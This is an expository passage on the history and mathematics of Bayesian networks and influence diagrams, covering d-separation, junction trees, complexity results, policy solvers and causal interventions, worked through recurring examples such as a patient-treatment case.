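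Geiger and Pearl prove completeness by constructing a counterexample for any pair of variables that d-separation fails to separate. Some path between such a pair is active, and they strip the graph down to this path and the arrows that lead from its colliders to the known variables. They then give the remaining variables a normal distribution in which neighbours have a small correlation, and show that the two ends of the path remain dependent. This distribution satisfies every judgement on the expert's list but violates the independence in question, so the independence does not follow from the list. Therefore, no test that uses only the graph can identify more independences than d-separation does. An analyst who knows more than the list, for instance that some variables are exact functions of their parents, can use a better test.

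Geiger and Pearl call the expert's list a "causal input list" only by analogy with a list in chronological order. The theorems are about association and hold for any order.

Pearl and his colleague Azaria Paz had also conjectured in 1985 that every general law of probabilistic independence follows from the four axioms. The conjecture was false, and Milan Studený later proved that no finite list of such axioms is enough. The theorems about d-separation still hold because they concern only lists with one independence judgement per variable.

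### Independences that a graph cannot show

A graph is an *independence map*, or I-map, of a distribution if every independence implied by d-separation in the graph holds in the distribution. It is a *perfect map* if the distribution also has no other independences. The distribution is then *faithful* to the graph, which matters when people try to infer causes from data.

Every distribution has an I-map. One can be built by taking the variables in some order and giving each the smallest sufficient set of parents. If any arrow were then removed, the graph would no longer be an I-map, but even with all its arrows it may miss some independences. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, which makes it an I-map of any distribution but also makes it useless.

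Shachter's coin contest, in which the player wins if two fair coins match, shows why some distributions have no perfect map. Any two of the three variables (first coin, second coin, prize) are independent, so a perfect map cannot have any arrows, because variables joined by an arrow can never be d-separated. But a graph without arrows implies that all three variables are mutually independent, which is false because the two coins determine the prize. The usual graph, with an arrow from each coin to the prize, is an I-map that leaves out two of the three pairwise independences.

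Such cases are not rare, and no compact notation can avoid them all. Geiger and Pearl cite Verma's result that no notation can record every possible pattern of independence in storage that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. An I-map is at least safe, since it may omit an independence but never adds a false one.

Conversely, Geiger and Pearl prove that every acyclic directed graph is a perfect map of some distribution. For each dependence in the graph, they take a distribution that has it and also satisfies all the graph's independences. They then combine these distributions independently, letting each variable's new value be the list of its values in all of them. An independence holds in the combination only if it holds in every component, so the combination has only the independences implied by the graph. The dependences and independences in any acyclic graph an expert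 draws are therefore consistent.

### Calculating with messages

The factorisation makes the probability of a full configuration easy to compute. But most questions concern one or two variables given some evidence, and answering them by brute force in the thirty-variable network could still mean adding up hundreds of millions of products.

Pearl's 1982 paper solved this problem for trees, in which each variable has at most one parent. Every variable has a simple processor that exchanges messages only with its neighbours. In 1986 he illustrated the method with a murder trial involving three suspects. The killer's identity influences who last held the weapon, which influences the fingerprint report. Testimony gives the suspects probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 of having held the weapon last. The likelihoods of the laboratory's report, given each suspect as the last holder, are 0.80, 0.60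 and 0.50. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, and rescaling these to sum to one gives updated probabilities of 0.676, 0.254 and 0.070.

A second laboratory reports likelihoods of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90. Its list simply joins the multiplication, and the probabilities become 0.516, 0.323 and 0.161.

To work out what the report implies about the killer's identity, the processor averages the likelihoods over the possible last holders of the weapon. Pearl assumes that the killer was the last to hold it with probability 0.8, and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the first suspect is the killer, the first laboratory's report has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75. The figures for the other two suspects are 0.61 and 0.54. The likelihoods differ less between possible killers than between possible holders of the weapon, because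 the killer may not have been the last to hold it.

Researchers had worried that sending messages in both directions would make beliefs keep reinforcing themselves. A stronger belief in a disease raises the expectation of its symptoms, which might in turn strengthen the belief in the disease. Pearl avoided this by storing the support from above a variable separately from the support from below, and by leaving out of each message whatever had come from its recipient, so that no evidence is counted twice. New information then spreads through the tree in a single pass, in time proportional to the longest path. Kim and Pearl extended the method in 1983 to variables with several parents, provided that only one path connects any two variables.

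The patient records don't meet this requirement, because a patient's condition affects recovery both directly and through treatment. C, T and R therefore form a loop, around which messages could circulate indefinitely. One remedy, *conditioning*, is to work out the answer separately for a severe and a mild condition, then average the two answers, weighted by the probability of each condition. In the records, 56% of severe cases and 82% of mild ones recovered. A patient with a positive test has a 0.82 probability of having a severe condition, so the chance that such a patient recovered is about 0.82 × 0.56 + 0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 0.61.

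The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a more general solution in 1988, now known as the *junction tree*. It groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, even when the original network is not a tree.

1. Draw a line between any two parents of the same child, and ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Add lines until every ring of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
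3. Make a cluster of each largest group of variables that are all joined to one another, and connect the clusters into a tree so that all the clusters containing a given variable are linked through others that contain it.
4. Multiply each of the network's tables into a cluster that contains its variables, and pass messages about the variables that neighbouring clusters share.

The patient records need only two clusters, {C, T, R} and {C, X}, which share C. After a positive test, {C, X} sends {C, T, R} the likelihoods 0.9 for severe and 0.2 for mild. That cluster multiplies its entries by these likelihoods and rescales the results. The entries with recovery again add up to about 0.61.

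Shachter (2013), in *Evidence Absorption and Propagation through Evidence Reversals*, compares these methods with the decision analysts' technique of reversing arrows by Bayes's theorem. He finds that Pearl's message passing, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's clustering and arrow reversal are the same algorithm when no variable has more than one parent.

### What compactness does not buy

The memory and computation a junction tree needs depend on its largest cluster, since a cluster of k two-valued variables needs a table of 2ᵏ entries. No cluster in a long chain has more than two variables, but in a densely connected network one cluster may contain most of the variables. Its table then grows exponentially with the size of the network, as the full joint table does.

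No rearrangement is likely to avoid this in general. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for all networks would also give a fast method for a large class of problems that people have long failed to solve quickly. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) states that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network, although some classes of network are much easier. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems must take exponential time, but no known method does better on all of them.

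Computing a single probability in a Bayesian network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to make each of a hundred statements true or false so that a long list of constraints holds, each involving three statements. A network can represent each statement as a fair coin and each constraint as a variable with three parents. A chain of further variables, with two parents each, then checks whether all the constraints hold. The last variable in the chain has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network is easy to write down because all its tables are small, but computing that probability also determines whether the puzzle can be solved.

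Approximation does not help in the worst case, because an estimate guaranteed to be within 10% of the true probability must still distinguish zero from a tiny positive number. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), they add that this holds for approximation in any sense, even with evidence about a single variable. If the evidence has a probability of one in a billion, a simulation that generates random patients will need about a billion of them to find one who matches. The hardness result applies to networks whose tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, as the puzzle's do, so the proof does not cover networks without such extremes.

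*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a note by the Princeton machine-learning group LIPS, points out that, under standard assumptions, a computer can quickly sample from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot quickly compute.

These limits have been less of an obstacle in practice than they sound. Pearl notes in his encyclopedia entry that one can estimate how much computation the exact methods need before running them, and switch to simulation if it is too much. Many networks that experts draw also have few arrows per variable, which tends to keep the clusters small. But this depends on the problem, and even a sparse network can have large clusters.

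### Joint configurations and Savage states

AI researchers often call joint configurations "states", which makes it easy to confuse the implicit state space with a list of Savage states. One of the patient's sixteen joint configurations is "severe, treated, recovered, positive". A Savage state replaces "treated, recovered" with whether the patient would recover with treatment and whether they would recover without it. There are also sixteen Savage states, but as with the smoker, the match is a coincidence. With three treatments to choose from, there would be 24 joint configurations and 32 Savage states.

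Patients with severe cases who were treated and recovered make up 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24% of the patients in the records. Some of them may have recovered because of the treatment, and others might have recovered without it. The nine numbers determine the exact size of this group, but not how many patients are of each kind.

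## Computing the best decision from an influence diagram, 1983 to now

A doctor can choose a treatment by comparing the chance of recovery under each option, which an influence diagram supplies. The doctor does not need to know which of the recovered patients would have recovered anyway. Until the early 1980s, analysts had to convert the diagram into a decision tree to solve it. Olmsted, in 1983, and Shachter, in 1986, worked out how to solve the diagram directly. Their method removes one node at a time until only the expected utility of the best policy is left.

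### Removing nodes one at a time

The method has four main operations, which Shachter sets out in his chapter.

- *Arc reversal* turns round an arrow between two chance nodes by Bayes's theorem.
- *Barren-node removal* deletes a decision node or an unobserved chance node that has no children, because nothing of value depends on it.
- *Chance-node removal* applies to a chance node whose only child is the value node. It averages the utility over the chance node's possible values.
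- *Decision-node removal* applies to a decision whose only child is the value node, provided the decision-maker knows all the value node's other parents. For each thing the decision-maker may know, it picks the option with the highest utility and records the choice.

Arc reversal is the only one that can make the diagram more complicated. To reverse an arrow from i to j, let A stand for all the other parents of either node. The new tables are

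$$P(j \mid A)=\sum_i P(i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\,P(j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j) \qquad P(i \mid j, A)=\frac{P(i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\,P(j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j)}{P(j \mid A)}$$

When an arc from i to j is reversed, each node inherits the other's parents, because Bayes's theorem works only if both probabilities are conditioned on the same background facts. Every inherited parent makes a probability table bigger. The arc can't be reversed if another directed path runs from i to j, because the reversal would create a cycle.

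The algorithm removes any barren node. If there are none, it removes the latest decision when the conditions allow. Otherwise, it picks a chance node that the decision-maker cannot observe before that decision, reverses any arrows from it to other chance nodes, and then removes it. A diagram with several value nodes also needs a step that adds two of them together.

The patient's diagram takes five steps.

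1. Recovery R has only one child, the value node, so the algorithm averages over it. The utility now depends on condition and treatment. It is 48 for a severe case with treatment and 40 without, and 78 for a mild case with treatment and 80 without.
2. Treatment T has to wait, because the utility depends on the condition, which the doctor cannot see. The condition C has to wait too, because it has a second child, the test X. Reversing the arrow from C to X gives the same probabilities as for the decision tree: 0.55 for a positive test, and 0.82 or 0.11 for severe illness after a positive or negative one.
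3. C now has only the value node as a child, and averaging over it gives the utilities in the table below.
4. The utility depends only on the treatment and the test result, which the doctor knows. The algorithm removes T by choosing the larger number in each row.
5. Averaging over the test result gives 0.55 × 53.5 + 0.45 × 75.6 ≈ 63.4.

| Test result | Utility if treated | Utility if untreated | Best choice |
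|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 53.5 | 47.3 | treat |
| Negative | 74.7 | 75.6 | do not treat |

The best policy is therefore to treat after a positive result only, and its expected utility is 63.4.

Arc reversal unnecessarily divides by the probability of the test result in step 2, since step 5 multiplies by it again. *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making* (Shachter and Ndilikilikesha, 2013), a 1993 conference paper, showed how to skip the division. For a positive test followed by treatment, one adds 0.45 × 48 for the severe cases to 0.10 × 78 for the mild ones, which gives 29.4. The other three combinations give 26 (positive, untreated), 33.6 (negative, treated) and 34 (negative, untreated). The best policy has a value of 29.4 + 34 = 63.4, as before. The saving is only a constant factor, but it applies at every reversal.

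### What the test is worth

An analyst finds the value of a piece of information by solving the diagram with and without the corresponding information arc. If the doctor decides without the test, X has no children, so the algorithm deletes it as barren. Treating everyone then gives an expected utility of 63, and treating no one gives 60. The test raises the best expected utility to 63.4, so it is worth 0.4.

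If the doctor could see the condition itself, the diagram would have an arrow from C to T. The doctor would treat only the severe cases, for an expected utility of (48 + 80)/2 = 64. Perfect information about the condition is therefore worth 1, and no test of the condition can be worth more.

Information has value only if it can change the choice. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 18.2 percentage points after a positive test and by 11.1 points after a negative one. Treatment itself lowers utility by 12 points, which lies between these figures, so the doctor should treat only after a positive test. If it lowered utility by 10 points, the doctor should treat everyone, and the test would have no value.

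*Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 2013), a 1994 conference paper, splits the value of information into a figure for each possible result. In a medical example, a positive test lowers the patient's expected utility by about 9.5, from 63 to 53.5, and a negative test raises it by about 12.6. The average of these changes, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.4. A single result can lower expected utility, but the average change is never negative, because the doctor can always ignore the test.

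Tests can also do harm. Shachter gives the example of a patient who may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection that is usually fatal without treatment. The standard drug has serious side effects, and the test for the disease is a biopsy that removes some brain tissue. The diagram has two decisions, whether to do the biopsy and whether to give the drug, and the biopsy result takes the value "not available" if the patient does not have a biopsy. The biopsy affects the patient's quality of life directly, through its complications, and indirectly, by improving the decision about the drug.

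This method cannot value information about recovery itself, because an arrow from recovery to treatment would create a cycle. Valuing that information requires additional variables for how the patient would respond to each option.

### Observations that cannot matter

An analyst can sometimes tell from the graph alone that an observation is useless. Suppose the doctor sees both the condition and the test result. The only path from the test result to recovery that avoids the treatment decision passes through the condition. Since the doctor already knows the condition, d-separation implies that the test result cannot improve the choice of treatment.

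More generally, a parent of a decision is *non-requisite* if the decision and its other parents d-separate it from every value node that descends from the decision. Removing its arrow into the decision does not change the expected utility of the best policy. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, a paper from 2000 (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013), applies this test to each decision in turn, starting with the last. The order matters because deleting an arrow into a later decision can close a path that made an earlier observation look useful. In the paper's example with four decisions, the fourth does not depend on the first or the third. Once those two arrows are deleted, the test shows that the third does not depend on the first either.

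The test never discards a useful observation, but it may keep a useless one. For example, if treatment cost 10, the patient's test result would still count as requisite, even though it would never change the doctor's choice.

The guarantee also assumes that the decision-maker's only goal is to maximise expected utility. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, note that a non-requisite observation may become useful if the goal is to improve the worst outcomes, or if the policy must keep some probability below a limit.

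### Choosing by inference

Arc reversal was not the only way to avoid a tree. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 2013), a workshop paper from 1988, turns the whole decision problem into a Bayesian network, so that any algorithm for inference can solve it. Cooper replaces the value node with a two-valued variable, success or failure, and rescales the utilities so that they can serve as probabilities of success. The patient's utilities run from −12 to 100, so the formula is

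$$P(\text{success} \mid r,t)=\frac{u(r,t)+12}{112}$$

After a positive test, the probability of success is 0.584 with treatment and 0.529 without. The option with the higher probability of success always has the higher expected utility.

In 1992, Shachter and Peot (2013) worked backward from the outcome to the decision in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*. They gave every option the same prior probability, treated success as observed, and calculated which option the decision-maker probably chose. For the patient, the probability of treatment given success is 52.5% after a positive test and 49.7% after a negative one, so the best decision is again to treat only after a positive test.

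This may look like wishful thinking, since it assumes a good result in order to choose an action. It works because of Bayes's theorem:

$$P(t \mid \text{success}, x)\ \propto\ P(\text{success} \mid t, x)\,P(t \mid x)$$

If the last factor is the same for every option, the most probable option is the one with the highest expected utility. The priors must be equal because if treatment had a prior probability of 60%, the method would wrongly select it even after a negative test. When there are several decisions, Shachter and Peot start from the last one and replace each in turn with a table that records its best policy.

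The reduction also lets decision-makers use approximate inference, and choosing an option may take less precision than estimating a probability. Cooper points out that an algorithm that narrows upper and lower bounds can stop once the lower bound for one option is above the upper bounds for all the others. How long this takes depends on how close the options are. After a positive test, treatment is better by 6.2 points. After a negative test, it is worse by only 0.9, and a simulation would need about thirty times as many random patients to detect this difference with the same confidence. But a wrong choice there would also lose the patient only 0.9 points.

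### Averaging and choosing in the right order

The junction tree, which groups variables into clusters that exchange messages, also needs a change before it can handle decisions. Inference in a Bayesian network only involves sums, and sums can be done in any order. A decision problem mixes sums with maximisations. For the patient, the expected utility of the best policy is

$$\sum_x \max_t \sum_c \sum_r P(x,c,r \mid t)\,u(r,t)$$

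The order of the operations represents what the doctor knows. The sum over test results is outside the maximisation because the doctor sees the test result before choosing, and the sum over conditions is inside because the doctor never sees the condition. Moving the maximisation to the front gives 63, the figure for a doctor with no test, while moving it inside the sum over conditions gives 64, the figure for a doctor who can see the condition.

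In 1994, *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 2013) built this order into a structure called a *strong junction tree*. The computation first eliminates the variables the decision-maker never observes, then the last decision, then the variables observed just before that decision, and so on back to the start.

The fixed order can make the clusters larger. The clusters for the patient records were {C, T, R} and {C, X}. In the strong junction tree, eliminating the condition before the treatment and the test links the treatment to the test, so {C, X} grows to {C, X, T}. One extra variable is harmless here, but in a large diagram the clusters can become too large to handle. *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2012) describes the method as typically infeasible for all but very small diagrams.

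Nilsson and Lauritzen first delete non-requisite arrows, which makes the computation much easier. They then solve for one decision at a time, so they can use an ordinary junction tree with any elimination order. In their four-decision example, this reduces the largest cluster from six variables to four.

### Decision-makers who forget

Much of the remaining computation comes from the no-forgetting rule, because a policy must specify a choice for every possible history. *Representing and solving decision problems with limited information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) illustrates this with a pig breeder. Once a month for three months, a vet gives a pig an imperfect test for a disease and decides whether to inject it with a drug that costs 100 Danish kroner. The breeder sells the pig in the fourth month, for more if it is healthy. A healthy pig has a 20% chance of catching the disease by the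 next month, or 10% with the injection. A sick pig has a 90% chance of staying sick, or 50% with the injection.

A vet with full records would know three test results and two earlier treatments by the third visit, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible histories. After a year of monthly visits, there would be 2²³, or more than eight million. But this breeder keeps no records for individual pigs, so the vet knows only the latest test result, and each decision needs a rule for two cases. In a *limited-memory influence diagram*, the decision-maker knows only what the arrows into each decision show.

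The policies are smaller, but finding the best combination of them can be harder. Lauritzen and Nilsson's method, *single policy updating*, improves one decision at a time while holding the others fixed. The expected utility never falls, but the method can stop before it finds the best combination. Suppose a day doctor and a night doctor each decide whether to give a patient a drug, and neither can find out what the other did. The patient has a 70% chance of recovery with neither drug, 50% with only one and 90% with both. If the search starts with neither doctor giving the drug, it stops there, because changing either decision alone lowers the chance of recovery to 50%.

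If the night doctor can read the day doctor's notes, the problem disappears. The night doctor should give the second drug exactly when the patient has had the first, and this rule is best whatever the day doctor does. With that rule fixed, the day doctor can see that giving the first drug leads to 90%.

Nilsson and Lauritzen give a general test for when a single pass is enough. A decision is *extremal* if the decision and its parents d-separate all the other decisions, and everything known when making them, from the value nodes that descend from it. An extremal decision has a policy that is best whatever policies the other decisions follow. A diagram is *soluble* if an analyst can find an extremal decision, fix its best policy, turn it into a chance node, and repeat until no decisions are left. The resulting policies are optimal.

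Every diagram with no-forgetting is soluble, starting from the last decision. Forgetting does no harm when the decision-maker sees the present state and the future depends only on that state and the present action. The pig breeder does lose by forgetting, because old test results would still give information about the pig's health. Zhang (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, proves that a closely related condition is the weakest one based on the graph alone that guarantees a correct answer from considering one decision at a time.

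The two doctors are a team with a shared goal. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) treats such a team as one person with an imperfect memory. In its example, two shipyard managers negotiate separately over one ship each, and neither knows what price the other has been offered. Detwarasiti and Shachter extend the search by changing several decisions at once. Changing both doctors' decisions together would find the plan with a 90% chance of recovery, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of decisions changed together.

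### How hard it is to find the best policy

For diagrams that are not soluble, no known method avoids this growth in every case. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with a game. Each of n players either adds a ball to an urn or removes one, without knowing how many balls it holds or what the others did. Trying to remove a ball from an empty urn puts two balls in, and trying to add one to an urn that holds two has no effect. The players win together if the urn ends up empty.

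It is easy to compute the chance of winning with a given plan by tracking the number of balls from one player to the next, but there are 2ⁿ plans. Mauá and colleagues prove that finding the best policies for diagrams with this structure is *NP-complete*, so, as with inference in Bayesian networks, a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The result holds even if no variable has more than three values and only one path connects any two variables. Pearl's message passing handles inference in such loop-free networks easily, so the difficulty lies in searching for a policy. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) adds that the problem stays hard when the decision-makers observe nothing.

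Approximation is more promising for influence diagrams than for Bayesian networks, within limits. A graph's *treewidth* is the size of the largest cluster in its best junction tree, minus one. If both the treewidth and the number of values per variable have a fixed limit, an algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the best expected utility, in time that grows only polynomially as the diagram gets larger or the percentage smaller. Mauá and colleagues show that without the limit on values, an efficient algorithm with any such guarantee is unlikely to exist.

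Exact methods can still work well on ordinary problems, even though the worst cases are hard. Mauá and colleagues build policies up in pieces and discard a piece if another is at least as good in every situation that could still arise. Their program solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible strategies, orders of magnitude faster than an earlier exact method. In *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, Khaled and Hansen (2013) search a compressed version of the decision tree and abandon a branch once it cannot lead to anything better than the best solution so far.

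### Solvers in 2026

Recent work uses commercial optimisation software to search for the best policy. Each entry in a policy, such as "treat after a positive test", becomes a variable that is either 0 or 1, and the software maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. An earlier formulation, Decision Programming, adds one variable for each joint configuration, so the patient's problem would need sixteen. Terho and colleagues observe that configurations with the same decisions and observations are always switched on or off together. Grouping them leaves four of these variables for the patient, one for each combination of test result and treatment. Their weights are the earlier values 29.4, 26, 33.6 and 34, and the software picks one option for each test result.

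Terho and colleagues compared their formulation with Decision Programming and a third formulation based on junction trees, using two problems. The first is the inspection and maintenance of a turbine, with two decisions and nine chance variables, which they divided into varying numbers of levels. The second is an oil prospector's choice of which geological tests to order before drilling. They generated 50 random versions of each problem and allowed an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each version. The table gives average times with the software's default settings.

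| Problem | Terho and colleagues | Junction trees | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 2 levels | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 6 s |
| Turbine, 3 levels | 3 s | 42 s | out of memory |
| Turbine, 4 levels | 49 s | 758 s, only 10 of 50 solved | out of memory |
| Turbine, 6 levels | 1,111 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| Oil, 6 tests | 10 s | 804 s | 1,878 s |
| Oil, 7 tests | 107 s | none solved | none solved |
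| Oil, 8 tests | out of memory | none solved | none solved |

The new formulation is much faster on both problems, but it still becomes impractical at eight geological tests. Terho and colleagues chose the kind of problem their method is meant for, with few decisions and no repeating structure. They say the junction-tree formulation does remarkably well on problems that repeat the same pattern over time, such as the pig breeder's.

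Widely used packages still rely on older ideas. According to Terho and colleagues, GeNIe by default computes the expected utility of every possible strategy and assumes no-forgetting. Hugin uses single policy updating, which may miss the best strategy when the decision-makers forget.

Optimisation software can also handle limits that apply to a policy as a whole. Suppose the hospital has enough of the drug for only half its patients. Treating only after a positive test would use it on 55% of them, which exceeds the limit. Treating only after a negative test would use it on 45%, for an expected utility of 26 + 33.6 = 59.6, and treating no one gives 60. If the doctor has to follow a fixed rule for each test result, the best permitted policy is to treat no one. The node-removal method cannot find this answer, because it chooses separately for each test result and does not calculate the total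 share of patients treated.

### Which arrows have to be right

All these methods use the same kind of probability. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, it is always the probability of some chance variables given the decisions and what the decision-maker has already seen. Two diagrams that have the same probabilities of this kind must therefore give the same policy and expected utility, even if their arrows point in different directions.

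An analyst could draw the arrow from test to condition from the start. That arrow would be false as a causal claim, but solving the diagram still gives a policy of treating only after a positive test, and a value of 0.4 for the test. Shachter's mid-1980s paper *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (Shachter, 2013) says that the arrows between chance variables "do not represent causality". They don't need to for computing a policy, as long as they connect variables that the decision cannot affect. The false arrow would matter only if the doctor could set the test result, as in calculations of the *value of control*, the gain from choosing a variable's value instead of just observing it.

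The method has stricter requirements for the effects of the decision. Jensen and colleagues require that no decision affects anything the decision-maker has already observed, so the treatment must not change the earlier test result. The recovery table must also give the chances of recovery if this doctor treats and if this doctor does not. The figures of 0.6 and 0.4 for severe cases come from records of other doctors' decisions, and none of the algorithms checks whether those figures still hold when this doctor decides.

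## When the arrows are read as causes, from 1988

A new doctor who uses recovery figures from other doctors' patients can be misled if she does not know what caused what in the records. The geneticist Sewall Wright faced a similar problem when he tried to work out how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns came from heredity and how much from their surroundings. He could not work this out from correlations alone, because a correlation combines all the routes that connect two variables.

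### Causal diagrams before a causal theory

Wright's answer was path analysis, which he invented in 1918. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, reconstructs the guinea-pig calculation. Wright first drew arrows for what he took to be the direct causes. Each arrow has a coefficient, and its square is the share of the effect's variation that comes from that cause. Heredity (h), the environment of the litter (e) and accidents of development (d) together account for all the variation in coat pattern, so

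$$h^2+e^2+d^2=1$$

The correlation between two animals is a sum over the paths that connect them, and each path contributes the product of its coefficients. For litter-mates, the hereditary part follows from Mendel's laws, and the correlation is h²/2 + e², where h² and e² are the shares of variation due to heredity and environment. With enough equations of this kind, Wright could solve for the shares. In a randomly mating group, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation, development for 57.5% and the environment for almost nothing.

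Path analysis measures the strength of causes that the investigator has already assumed. Dong notes that reversing the arrow from development would change the first equation to h² + e² = 1, and so change the answers. The statistician Karl Pearson regarded causation as no more than perfect correlation, and his follower Henry Niles attacked path analysis in 1922. Dong thinks this hostility explains only part of the method's slow acceptance. The diagrams were also unfamiliar, and nobody had shown rigorously what one could infer from them.

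In the 1980s people again thought of causes when they drew arrows, but they had no theory to connect the two. In their 1988 paper on causal networks, Verma and Pearl explained an arrow as running from a direct cause to its effect, but their proofs did not depend on that reading. Decision analysts were more wary of causal language. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) recall that causality was long "taboo" in their field, although choosing an action for its results is clearly a causal idea.

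They had themselves broken the taboo in a modest way in a 1986 workshop paper, *A Backwards View for Assessment*. In it, Shachter and Heckerman (2013) advised experts to state probabilities from cause to effect, even for a program that would reason from effect to cause. In their example, heart failure and a kidney disorder arise independently, and both make the ankles swell. An expert who works from causes can describe each disease separately. An expert who works from symptoms has to say how likely heart failure is for every combination of X-ray, ankle and urine findings, and then how the kidney disorder depends on those findings and on heart failure. Shachter and Heckerman treated causality as a primitive notion and did not define it. Their advice was only about convenience, since the diagrams drawn in the two directions give the same probabilities.

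### Graphs that fit the same records

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed how much of a graph the independences determine. Two variables are *adjacent* if an arrow joins them in either direction. A collider is *unshielded* if its two parents are not adjacent. They proved that two acyclic directed graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders.

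One half of the proof shows that both features can be determined from the independences. If two variables are adjacent, no set of other variables d-separates them. If they are not adjacent, the set of all their parents does. Suppose that a and b are not adjacent but both are adjacent to c. Every set that d-separates a from b must exclude c if c is a collider between them, because knowing c would open the path, and must include c otherwise. The other half shows by induction that any active path in one graph has a counterpart in the other, so no further detail of the arrows affects d-separation.

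The graph of the patient records has arrows from condition C to treatment T, from C and T to recovery R, and from C to test X. Recovery is a shielded collider because its parents, C and T, are adjacent. If the arrow between C and T is reversed, the graph has the same adjacencies and still has no unshielded colliders, so the two graphs are Markov equivalent. The second graph needs only new tables for T and C to fit the records. In these tables, half the patients were treated, and the condition was severe in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients. All sixteen joint configurations then have the same probabilities as in the first graph.

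Each graph describes a possible hospital. In the first, nurses noted each patient's condition on admission, and doctors gave the drug mostly to the severe cases. In the second, nurses noted the condition the day after the drug, and the drug had made many patients worse.

In both hospitals 66% of the treated patients recovered, against 72% of the untreated. The consequences of a new decision are quite different.

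| | Recovery if all are treated | Recovery if none are | Utility if all are treated | Utility if none are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C causes T | 0.75 | 0.60 | 63 | 60 |
| T causes C | 0.66 | 0.72 | 54 | 72 |

A doctor should treat everyone in the first hospital and no one in the second. Treating no one in the first loses 3 points of utility, and treating everyone in the second loses 18. Even a million more records of the same four variables would not distinguish the two graphs, because both imply the same frequencies.

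### Setting a variable instead of observing it

The figures in the table come from a rule for computing what happens when someone sets a variable. *Decision Making via Graphical Models*, a 2014 chapter by the philosopher David Danks, gives an example of why such a rule is necessary. Someone with grey hair is probably over fifty, but dyeing one's hair grey does not make one older. To *condition* on grey hair is to look only at the people who have it, while to *intervene* is to give someone grey hair from outside, leaving every other mechanism as it was. Pearl writes this intervention as do(grey).

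In a Bayesian network each table stands for one mechanism, if the arrows are causes. An intervention on treatment replaces the table for treatment and touches no other. So the probability of a configuration after the intervention is the usual product with one factor missing:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid do(t))=\prod_{X_i\neq T}P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

for configurations in which treatment has the value t, and zero for all others. This is the *truncated factorisation*. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, derives it from a model with one equation per variable, and credits equivalent results to James Robins in 1986 and to Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines in 1993. Economists had the underlying idea in 1960, when Robert Strotz and Herman Wold represented a policy by wiping out an equation.

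For the first hospital, the full product is P(c) P(t | c) P(r | c, t) P(x | c). Deleting the factor for treatment leaves P(c) P(r | c, t) P(x | c), and summing over the test result and the condition gives the *adjustment formula*:

$$P(r\mid do(t))=\sum_c P(r\mid c,t)\,P(c)$$

Ordinary conditioning gives almost the same expression:

$$P(r\mid t)=\sum_c P(r\mid c,t)\,P(c\mid t)$$

Conditioning on treatment and intervening differ only in their weights. Conditioning averages over the patients the old doctors chose to treat, 80% of them severe cases, while intervening averages over all patients, half of them severe cases. The probability of recovery when treatment is set by intervention is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. For the second hospital, the factor for treatment is just P(t). Deleting it leaves P(c | t) in place, because the drug still affects the condition, and the result is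 the recorded frequency of 0.66.

One can also apply the formula by reweighting patients. Among 1,000 patients in the first hospital, the doctors treated 400 severe cases, of whom 240 recovered, and 100 mild cases, of whom 90 recovered. Severe cases had a 0.8 chance of treatment, so each treated severe patient stands for 1.25 severe patients. Mild cases had a 0.2 chance, so each treated mild patient stands for five. The weighted recoveries are 240 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 750 out of 1,000, again 0.75.

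Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, make the same comparison with a drug trial of 700 people. When the third variable is the patient's sex, which can influence who takes the drug, they adjust for it and find that the drug raises recovery from 78% to 83%, although the raw totals make it look harmful. When the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug affects, they should not adjust for it, and the raw totals are right. In a randomised trial no arrow runs into treatment, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

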